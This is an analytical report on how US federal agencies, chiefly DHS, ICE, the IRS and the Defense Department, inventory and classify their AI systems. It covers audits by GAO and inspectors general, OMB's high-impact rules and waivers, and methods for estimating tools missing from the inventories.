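The audit also found that DHS had documented 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The inspector general blamed the lack of a "formalized process to identify, review, and validate data", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. GAO had found something similar a year earlier from just two entries. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern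 AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that DHS officials agreed with the inspector general's analysis, which identified 20 areas for improvement.

DHS's public inventory grew quickly after 2023. It had 158 active uses in December 2024, or 198 by the count in New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, which presumably includes inactive ones. In January 2026 Nextgov counted 238, including 83 at Customs and Border Protection and 51 at ICE. ICE has certainly been buying and building more AI, but better reporting also makes an inventory longer, so the totals alone don't show how much AI use has spread through the department.

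An agency can fill in a required inventory field without giving much information, so a check for blank fields can miss the problem. Under the 2024 rules, DHS had to describe the main risks of each system that affected rights or safety, and how it had dealt with them. For every such system without an extension, Customs and Border Protection gave the same answer, that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". These systems made up a third of all the rights- or safety-impacting AI that DHS had deployed, according to *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an early 2025 analysis on the national security law site Just Security. One of them was CBP One, a phone app for people seeking asylum at the border. DHS had published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy document months earlier, so it could evidently have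 revealed more in the inventory.

### How GAO and the critics can both be right

GAO found gaps in DHS's 2023 AI inventory. In February 2026, it found that the inventory DHS had published the month before contained the required information, EconoTimes reports. Eight months later, in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. They also argued that the public could not use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of particular systems.

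The entry for ICE's translation tool shows how an inventory can contain the required information and still mislead. ICE listed the tool as not yet deployed in the January 2026 version, but the version DHS posted in July listed it as deployed since June 2025. If the later entry is right, officers had already been using the tool for seven months when DHS told the public it was not in service. An auditor checking only for blank fields would have passed the January entry, because the deployment status was filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool was a high-impact one used for immigration interviews. He praised the new entry for disclosing the vendor, risks and safeguards, but said ICE had hidden the tool from the public, intentionally or not.

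This was also more than a year after DHS adopted its guidance on verifying entries. One error doesn't prove that officials ignored the guidance, but somebody at ICE knew the tool was running, and the inventory manager was supposed to consult people with operational knowledge of it.

In January, DHS reported that protocols for monitoring Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, for harms to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties were still in development. In an update dated 12 June, it changed its answer to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes points out that the entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate. Readers can't tell whether ICE built a monitoring system in those five months or an official just picked a different option from the menu.

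The word "sufficient" makes this worse because it is ICE's judgment of its own monitoring, and the entry gives no standard for assessing it. A useful answer would give the number of scans, the number of wrong matches officers found, and what ICE did about them. Even a statement that ICE had not yet measured the error rate would be more informative.

GAO checked whether DHS had given answers, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford complained that the answers weren't detailed enough to help someone judge the systems. Both are plainly right about Mobile Fortify. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's more serious charge, that DHS fell short of the government's own standards, seems harder to reconcile with GAO's result, but GAO assessed the January version in February, so its finding can't settle whether DHS was complying in October. After GAO's assessment, DHS missed OMB's April deadline for documenting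 safeguards by about three months. In its July version, it also moved some systems out of the high-impact category and deleted answers it had previously given.

Sometimes a filled-in description conflicts with evidence from outside the agency. DHS describes ELITE, a system that the software company Palantir built for ICE, as a tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants for officers to review. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that 404 Media obtained internal ICE materials that describe ELITE as also able to map potential targets for deportation, compile dossiers on them, and score how likely it is that someone lives at an address. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to find areas with many possible targets.

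The two accounts can both be true, because a system that maps people must first extract their addresses. DHS may have described one function correctly and left out those that matter most to the people on the map. Sworn testimony is good evidence because officers have no obvious reason to exaggerate what their software does, but it doesn't show how often ICE uses each function or how accurate the scores are. Engelberg-Nolan and her co-authors note that the public record still lacks information on ELITE's precise data sources and accuracy.

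### How checkers find missing uses

To find omissions, a checker needs a second list to compare with the published inventory. The most direct one is the agency's internal inventory, but usually only auditors can see it, and it can be incomplete too. In 2021 GAO surveyed federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that most of those using facial recognition did not track which outside systems their staff used, such as those owned by states or private companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking them, and reports that ten had done so by November 2023. An agency may therefore omit a tool because its managers don't know about it, and not always because it wants to conceal it.

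More people can check an inventory against contracts. A purchase record normally gives the vendor, date and price, and officials create it to pay a bill, regardless of what they later put in the inventory. For example, ICE's spending on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, would lead a checker to look for a matching inventory entry. But a contract proves only that an agency bought a tool, which it may never have used. Tools built by an agency's own engineers may have no contract at all, and AI also arrives as a new feature in software that the agency bought years ago for another purpose.

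The E-Government Act of 2002 separately requires agencies to assess and document the privacy effects of systems that collect, store or share personal information. The Stanford researchers used these privacy filings to show that the traveler face recognition service at Customs and Border Protection was missing from the DHS inventory. But Just Security observed that DHS's privacy assessments do not systematically disclose whether a system uses AI. Loftus (2026) also reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that DHS never published the legally required assessment for ELITE, so someone relying on privacy filings alone would have missed that system.

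Journalists find tools that appear in neither source, because people leak documents to them. In July 2026, 404 Media obtained a list of dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE, as reported in Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026). Such a list is valuable because the agency did not prepare it for the public. It is not a list of AI systems, however, so a checker would have to work out which tools use AI before treating any as missing from the inventory.

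The easiest list to compare an inventory with is an older version of it, provided that somebody saved one. When FedScoop compared the January and July 2026 versions from DHS, it found that an entry for AskTSA had disappeared. This tool sorted questions from travelers and summarized their concerns for human agents at the Transportation Security Administration, which had used it since December 2024. DHS marked four other tools as retired but deleted this one without explanation. The comparison also showed that DHS had listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Comparing versions is a good way to catch deletions and changed answers, but it can't find a tool that DHS left out of every version.

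Public pressure sometimes leads agencies to add missing tools to their inventories. DHS added facial comparison tools to its inventory in the fall of 2023, and Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning" (*FedScoop*, 2023). A late addition shows that the previous year's inventory was incomplete if the tool was already in use then, whatever the reason it was left out.

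Agencies can lawfully omit some AI uses from their public inventories. The DHS intelligence office falls under a separate national security framework that does not require public disclosure. The Department of Defense is exempt from some of the inventory requirements, and GAO excluded it from a later count of generative AI uses for that reason. A checker who finds an unlisted tool therefore still has to establish that the agency was required to list it. Even if every agency follows the rules, the public inventory may omit much of the government's AI.

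### Estimating what both lists miss

Comparing two lists of AI uses shows which uses are on only one of them. In principle, the comparison can also be used to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If half are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

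Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department's inventory has 120 AI tools. Researchers compile their own list of 50 from contracts and news stories, and 30 of those 50 are also in the inventory. The inventory therefore captured 30 out of 50, or 60%, of the tools that the researchers found. If it captured the same share of all the department's tools, the total is 120 divided by 0.6, which is 200. As a formula:

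estimated total = (tools on list A × tools on list B) ÷ tools on both lists = (120 × 50) ÷ 30 = 200

Together, the two lists contain 140 different tools. By this estimate, the inventory is missing 80 tools, 20 that the researchers found and 60 that are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a tool in the inventory is as likely as any other tool to appear on the researchers' list. This is probably false for AI inventories, and the assumption can fail in either direction. Large, expensive systems tend to have public contracts, press coverage and an inventory entry, while a small program that one office wrote for itself may have none of these. Suppose the department really has 100 large tools and 250 small ones. The inventory lists 120 tools, 70 large and 50 small, and the researchers find 50, 40 large and 10 small. If the inventory includes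 the same shares of the tools the researchers found, 70% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones, then 28 large tools and two small ones are on both lists. The overlap is again 30, so the formula again gives 200, but the true number is 350.

Journalists can bias the estimate in the other direction, because an unlisted tool is more newsworthy than a listed one. Suppose that ten of the researchers' 50 tools came from reporters who were looking for omissions. These ten are not a fair sample of the department's tools. Removing them leaves 40 tools with an overlap of 30, and the estimate falls to 160. The same raw counts are therefore compatible with 160 tools or 350, depending on how the second list was compiled.

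Researchers can also make errors when matching entries. A contract may name a product while the inventory describes a purpose, such as processing tips from the public, and a researcher might not realize that both refer to the same system. If researchers missed five of the 30 matches, they would calculate a total of 240 instead of 200.

The method would not work on the internal and public lists in the inspector general's DHS audit if officials draw up the public list by selecting from the internal one. Every public entry would then be on both lists, and the formula would return the length of the internal list, however many tools that list had missed. The leaked ICE list would be a better choice because it was not derived from the inventory. Even then, the result would cover only surveillance tools at one agency, and those that don't use AI would have to be removed first.

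The minimum still holds despite these problems, and it doesn't require assuming independence. In the invented example, the department has at least 140 tools and its inventory omits at least 20, provided that the matches are right and the rules covered all 20. The larger estimate is best treated as a reason to keep looking, and researchers who publish that kind of estimate should also publish both lists so that others can check the matches.

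### The UK register

The United Kingdom's register has a narrower scope and longer entries. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. Officials explain in prose how the tool works, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what the risks are. A reader learns much more from such a record than from a menu option containing the word "sufficient", although the public body is still describing its own tool.

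The UK government announced in February 2024 that the records would be mandatory for central departments under policy, not statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the register had only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have added more since. At about the same time, DHS alone listed 158 active uses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UK, because the American inventories include many internal tools that the UK standard doesn't cover, and because a full record takes longer to write than a spreadsheet row. But the register, like the American inventories, can't show the rate of compliance without a count of the tools that should have a record.

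## How classification and waivers decide who must comply

OMB's memo M-25-21 requires safeguards for an AI system in an agency's inventory only if the system is high-impact, and the agency that runs the system decides whether it is. Agencies labeled 445 of roughly 3,600 uses high-impact in 2025, or 12%, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A compliance rate for high-impact AI therefore depends on which systems agencies label high-impact as well as how they treat them.

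### The rule and its exits

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services. Effects that are legal, binding or material count too. OMB also presumes that 15 listed kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, matching faces for law enforcement, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud.

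To overcome the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

OMB gave agencies two instructions that are hard to apply together. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so human sign-off doesn't exempt it. But under a footnote, AI can contribute to a decision in one of the presumed categories without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for that decision. OMB doesn't explain how much influence makes an output a principal basis. The presumption is also circular, because OMB applies it to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, it could let an agency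 skip the written explanation too if the agency thinks its tool doesn't meet that description.

If a use is high-impact, the agency must apply seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan for the risks; if it can't see the model, query it or have the vendor run the agency's data | OMB sets no pass mark |
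| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights; obtain an independent review; have an official sign to accept the risk | The official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's concerns |
| Ongoing monitoring | Test and review the system periodically for harm and for changes in the system or its use | "Where feasible" |
| Operator training | Train staff to interpret this particular system's output | The agency decides how often |
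| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use, and a fail-safe against serious harm | The fail-safe applies only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeals process can serve |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments in decisions | "Where appropriate" |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They then had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fell short.

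An agency could reach full compliance by applying the practices, retiring the system, or deciding that the rule didn't cover it. It could also move the system back to a pilot, because OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices "where practicable". A waiver leaves the system in the high-impact category but excuses it from particular practices. Applying the practices adds safeguards, and retiring a system removes its risks along with its benefits, but deciding that the rule doesn't apply may change nothing for the people the system affects.

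### What agencies had changed by April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and looked at how their inventories had changed. It found that agencies used all three routes.

| Agency | Earlier inventory | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | No sections for the minimum practices | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or back in pre-deployment |
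| Energy | Two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Neither is high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records management system classed as high-impact | The system is not high-impact; the one deployed high-impact use is still incomplete |
| NASA | Not reported | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
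| State | Three high-impact uses, one of them a pilot | The pilot is retired; the other two entries have no information on appeals |
| Labor | No risk levels | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| General Services Administration | None posted with the other agencies' | An inventory without risk levels |

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information. VA, which had more high-impact uses than any other agency, made the most progress, completing the fields for 90 of them. This greatly improved its documentation, but the entries are still VA's own account of its testing and monitoring.

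A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed two steps as unfinished. If the system was already in service, NASA had missed the deadline. If it was still in development, the agency had time to finish, but it was too early to call the guardrails complete.

Energy's change was probably reasonable, because a general office assistant like Copilot will seldom be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The original label may have been a mistake. But that depends on how the laboratory's staff use Copilot, and Energy did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

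The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security (DHS), and Health and Human Services (HHS) had posted no update. The missing updates from Justice and DHS are especially important because high-impact uses made up 36% of Justice's inventory and 23% of DHS's, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. DHS had been partly shut down for more than 50 days by then, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

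HHS had less to update because it classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, neither of them deployed. It initially presumed that 13 others were high-impact, then ruled them out. In 2024 it applied the equivalent label to a tool for handling reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry in 2025 covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided that this was not high-impact. The department may have dropped the riskier function, or it may have only changed the description. FedScoop asked HHS about its classifications several times and got no answer.

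DHS finally posted its update in July. It filled in most of the missing safeguard answers, but FedScoop found that it had also used every available way to take tools out of the safeguard requirements. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity app for travelers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already provided. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised one tool, its "Answer Engine" for screening, to high-impact and described its safeguards.

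Even where these changes were justified, they don't account for the period from April to July. Agencies had to stop using noncompliant systems on 3 April, and DHS has not said which of its systems were running without the required practices after that date.

### Keeping the original list

Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact systems in January and has applied all the minimum practices to five of them, so its compliance rate is 50%. By April it has reclassified three of the other five as not high-impact, moved one back to a pilot and retired one. Its compliance rate is now 100%, although it has added no safeguards.

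| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed systems classed as high-impact | 10 | 5 |
| Of these, systems with all the practices | 5 | 5 |
| Compliance rate | 50% | 100% |
| Original systems still in use without all the practices | 5 | 4 |

The rate doubles because the denominator falls from ten to five. The only real change is that one system was retired, which reduces the number of systems running without full safeguards from five to four.

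The remedy is to keep the January list fixed and report what happened to every system on it. In this example, five of the ten have safeguards, one is out of service, three are running under a new classification and one is running as a pilot. Each exit needs a date, a reason and a note of any safeguards that remain. Systems added after January belong on a separate list, so that a batch of new, well-documented tools doesn't obscure what happened to the old ones. An exit should not automatically count as a failure, because some reclassifications correct a mistake.

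Using a fixed list would hardly change VA's result. Assuming the department added no high-impact uses in the meantime, its original list had 94 deployed systems, of which 90 (96%) had completed fields and four had left service. Energy has no deployed high-impact uses left, so it has no compliance rate to calculate, but a fixed list would show two systems that left because they were reclassified.

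Outsiders need stable identification numbers to follow systems in this way, and some agencies don't provide them. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name when it compared 2025 with 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies had labeled 351 uses in 2024. Brookings found that 175 had kept an equivalent label and 32 had lost it, a retention rate of 85% among the uses it could match. The other 144 had no match, perhaps because agencies had retired or renamed them, so the share of all 351 that kept the label could be anywhere from 50% to 91%.

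Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. Eight other uses gained the label.

### ELITE and the human-review argument

DHS used the same reason for ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE has used since June 2025 to find people for immigration enforcement. The department presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it was not. DHS says in its inventory entry that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", that officers review and validate them before acting, and that enforcement decisions depend on the full investigation.

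There is a sensible argument for this. An address is not a reason to arrest anyone. If ELITE extracts an address from a warrant, and an officer reads the warrant and confirms the address, the warrant is the basis for what the officer does next, and the AI has only saved some reading.

The fullest official version of this argument concerns hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM, the federal personnel office, advises that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but the views in it are not official OMB determinations and do not cover law enforcement.

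Under OPM's test, "[a]sserted human validation or review does not, by itself, remove a use" from the high-impact category. The official must be able to reach the same result from the source documents, and the file must show that the official's judgment justified the decision. If officials approve AI outputs without checking the underlying record, or restate the AI's reasons for rejecting someone, the use is high-impact.

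ELITE's address extraction could pass this test if officers check the source records. The mapping and address scoring described in the leaked ICE materials would be much less likely to pass. An officer can check an extracted address against a warrant but can't easily use the warrant to reconstruct a probability score. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* reports that ICE uses the tool to direct enforcement activity. If the map leads a team to choose one neighborhood over another, its output is surely a principal basis for that choice. DHS's justification covers only the extraction, where its argument is strongest. If the reporting is right, DHS should have classed ELITE as high-impact, or at least explained why the mapping and scoring didn't count.

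Critics also doubt that human review works as well as agencies assume. Just Security noted in early 2025, when DHS was already using this argument under the previous OMB memo, that people's tendency to defer to automated outputs is well documented. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, adds that once officials have read an output, it affects their judgment even when they believe they are deciding independently.

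Her best example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to an object. Yet agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent who looks at the image can dismiss a false alarm about a cow, but will never review a person the system failed to flag. Officers using ELITE likewise review only the leads the tool gives them.

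Froude goes too far in claiming that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, has that label. Her argument about influence would also cover almost anything an official reads, which would make the word "principal" redundant. Just Security's reading is more convincing. OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so AI can qualify even if it is only one of several important factors.

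Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. She told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that this would be a much easier line to draw. She is right, but this test would also cover many harmless tools, such as one that sorts an applicant's documents by date.

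Evidence about the officers' review would be more useful than another definition. ICE could publish how often officers reject ELITE's leads and compare that rate with the tool's error rate in a checked sample. If 10% of the sampled addresses were wrong but officers rejected only 1% of leads, they would be missing most of the errors. DHS's entry for ELITE contains neither figure.

Human review also needs staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that his department no longer had the resources for it. He was talking about IT work, not decisions about people's rights, and an official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favored keeping humans involved. But an agency that decides the requirements don't cover a tool because officers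 check its output should revisit that decision if the officers leave. OPM's model wording for hiring tools commits an agency to do so if audits show that the review isn't working. OMB has no such requirement for other tools.

### The Small Business Administration's missing process

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was among the agencies that reported no high-impact AI uses at the April deadline. In September, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA's report is therefore weak evidence that it had no such uses.

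The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot program meant to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The auditors believed the program was high-impact, but SBA managers told them it was not, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The auditors have the better argument, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. SBA might have been able to exempt the program as a pilot, but that would have required a certification from its chief AI officer, and a program exempted as a pilot can still be high-impact.

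SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close them after seeing evidence that the agency has acted. GAO reported in May that SBA had published its first inventory only in March 2026, and that officials said they couldn't explain the delay because of missing documentation and staff turnover.

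One disputed program shows that auditors can check a classification by comparing what the system does with OMB's list, but a single case can't show how often agencies misclassify their AI. FedScoop reports that the 2025 inventories contain only 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, so auditors could feasibly review every one.

### Flexibility and waivers

Agencies can also apply the high-impact label too widely. OPM complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post about its hiring memo, that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard while the average federal hire took 87 days. From interviews with federal technologists, Brookings also identified a risk-averse culture as an obstacle to adopting AI. Every impact assessment takes staff time, so an agency that assesses a harmless office assistant has less time to assess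 a face-matching app.

OPM doesn't show how much of the 87 days AI would save, or how much of the delay in adopting it comes from the high-impact label. OPM also reminds agencies in the memo that the label doesn't prohibit a tool. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop, in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), that the guidance was generally a positive step. But he objected that AI could summarize and recommend job candidates, which obviously affects who gets hired, without being subject to the minimum practices.

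A waiver is often a better way to provide flexibility than a narrow reading of "principal basis", because the system remains high-impact and the practices that aren't waived still apply. To grant one, the chief AI officer must personally decide, after a written risk assessment of the particular system, that a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, a waiver can be justified for an automatic safety system that must act instantly to prevent an accident, since requiring human approval first would make it more dangerous.

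Waivers also create a better record, because the agency must report each one to OMB, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. Classifying a tool as not high-impact removes all seven practices at once and requires no yearly recertification, so an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has good reason to do that instead. That may be why FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. One of the few excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver because Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

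DHS has since given itself a much broader waiver power. Its revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of people, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift the surveillance ban indefinitely, without telling Congress or the public and without review by DHS's privacy and civil rights offices.

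Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on its face the directive doesn't let DHS ignore OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this will restrain a determined official, and called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". Protections that exist only in DHS's own rules, such as the surveillance ban, are at greater risk. If DHS can lift that ban without telling anyone, outsiders who find a prohibited use won't know whether the department broke its rule or waived it.

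## Audits that inspect the records behind a claim

An auditor with a legal right to DHS's records could ask whether the department had lifted its surveillance ban and demand to see the written waiver. If the people who should hold a record can't produce it for an auditor, it probably doesn't exist, whereas outsiders who can't find a record don't know whether it is missing or just private.

An audit with access to an agency's records starts from a practice the agency is supposed to follow. The auditors choose some systems, request the records the practice should have produced, interview staff, and compare their answers with the records. For example, the AI policy of the IRS, the US tax agency, requires an independent review of every high-impact use. An auditor can pick one system and ask for the review, its date and the reviewer's name. If the reviewer helped build the system, the review was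 not independent, which no menu option in the inventory would reveal.

Auditors can also select systems that the public can't see. GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, 65 of which were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The remaining 61 match the number of IRS uses that FedScoop found in the Treasury Department's public inventory.

Some of the best evidence comes from records that nobody wrote for an auditor. A log of visits to AI services, for example, is harder to embellish than a written policy on those visits. In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, recommended that the IRS search its network traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI services and then restrict access further.

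### Data checks at the IRS

TIGTA published an audit of the IRS's high-impact AI in September 2026. According to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, IRS program managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had been checking the quality of the data their AI used. TIGTA compared this claim with the documentation for five uses and found that one had documents describing numerous testing processes and procedures, while the other four had no testing documentation.

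Managers in the unit that compiles the IRS's AI inventory also said they had completed the checks and considered whether the data was the right "fit" for each use. They accepted that better records would probably lead to better decisions about risk. But TIGTA found that they had not prioritized writing down or standardizing the procedures.

The four empty files are compatible with very different behavior, and an auditor would need other evidence to work out what happened.

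| What staff may have done | What an auditor could look for |
|---|---|
| Checked the data properly but kept no record | Saved code, query logs, corrected data, and staff who separately describe the same problems |
| Checked the data badly | Errors that appear when the auditor repeats the check, or staff who describe different methods for the same system |
| Not checked the data | No trace in code or logs, and staff who can't name anything they found |

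Data scientists probably looked at the data for the four, because they can hardly build a model without doing so. But without a written standard, they could honestly call a quick search for blank fields a data quality check. If the IRS trained a model on old audits to spot underreported income, for example, staff might confirm that every row is complete but never check whether the taxpayers audited in the past resemble those the model will now rate. It is likely that nobody, including their managers, can say whether the checking was good enough.

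TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt a standard process for assessing data and document the results. IRS managers agreed and said they had already done both.

The audit's other main finding, on OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI, is easier to interpret. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of its AI. An impact assessment is itself a document that an official must sign, so if no document exists, the assessment OMB requires has not been done, whereas a test may have been run even if its record is missing.

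The IRS agreed to follow OMB's requirements and said it would complete impact assessments for "currently deployed high-impact AI use cases as of November 2026". Unless it had waivers, the IRS was therefore still running some high-impact systems almost six months after OMB's April deadline for assessing them or switching them off. It is also unclear whether November 2026 is the deadline for finishing the assessments or the date for deciding which systems need one.

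### How much five cases can show

TIGTA's figures of 20% and 80% represent one case and four cases, so they are weaker evidence than they sound. Even one case without records is enough to disprove a claim that the IRS had documented its data checks for all its high-impact AI, and TIGTA found four. One team had kept such records, so doing so was feasible.

Estimating the share of all high-impact uses that lack records is much harder. Suppose the IRS has ten high-impact uses, a number invented for illustration. Four have no records and one does, so the share without records is between 40% and 90%, depending on the five that nobody examined. With 20 uses, the range would be 20% to 95%. These limits hold regardless of how TIGTA chose its cases.

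If the auditors drew the five at random from a large number of uses, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share without records runs from 28% to more than 99%. If the IRS had kept records for 90% of its uses, the chance of finding four or more gaps in a random five would be about 1 in 2,200, so a rate that high is very implausible. If it had kept records for half of them, the chance would be 19%, so that rate is plausible. These calculations don't apply if the auditors chose systems that looked risky or poorly run.

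A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show whether staff had run the checks. Examining the code and logs behind the four undocumented cases would be a better way to find out than collecting 40 more empty files.

### Responsible AI at the Defense Department

Audits matter even more at the Defense Department, which GAO notes is exempt from the AI inventory requirement. Outsiders therefore have no official public list of the department's systems to compare with contracts or news reports, and no published answers about safeguards to question. Department officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 but told GAO the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

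In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of the Department of Defense's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls Responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set six priority areas in 2021. In 2022 it issued a plan that assigned 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance and oversight, while the military services and defense agencies, known as components, carry out much of the work.

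The department has produced much of what it promised, including guidance, tools, and a working council where the components are supposed to solve problems together. One of the first tasks it finished was getting each component to name or hire a Responsible AI lead.

But the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four components had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting other components' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it should meet. Even during the gap, an outsider who found the memo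 creating the council would reasonably have marked the commitment as met.

The department had also authorized ten posts for Responsible AI in the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete in April 2026, so at most 35 (55%) were finished about four years after the plan came out. Like the Stanford count, that percentage gives every task equal weight, but it comes from the department's internal tracking rather than from what a researcher could find online.

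GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025, asking each about one AI use. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI priorities. GAO warned that these results can't be generalized to the whole department, according to EconoTimes. The ten uses are less than 3% of the 378 reported.

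These answers are weaker evidence than the IRS files because they are mostly statements by the people responsible for the work. The unfavorable answers are more credible than the favorable ones, since an official has little reason to pretend not to know whether a military system will have monitoring. The seven who promised monitoring may well provide it, but a survey taken before deployment can't confirm that. The survey was more useful for finding obstacles. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that vendors' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

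During the audit, the department also issued a January 2026 strategy that called for an "AI first" force and said that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Checking progress on the 2022 plan therefore means measuring a program whose aims the department has partly redefined.

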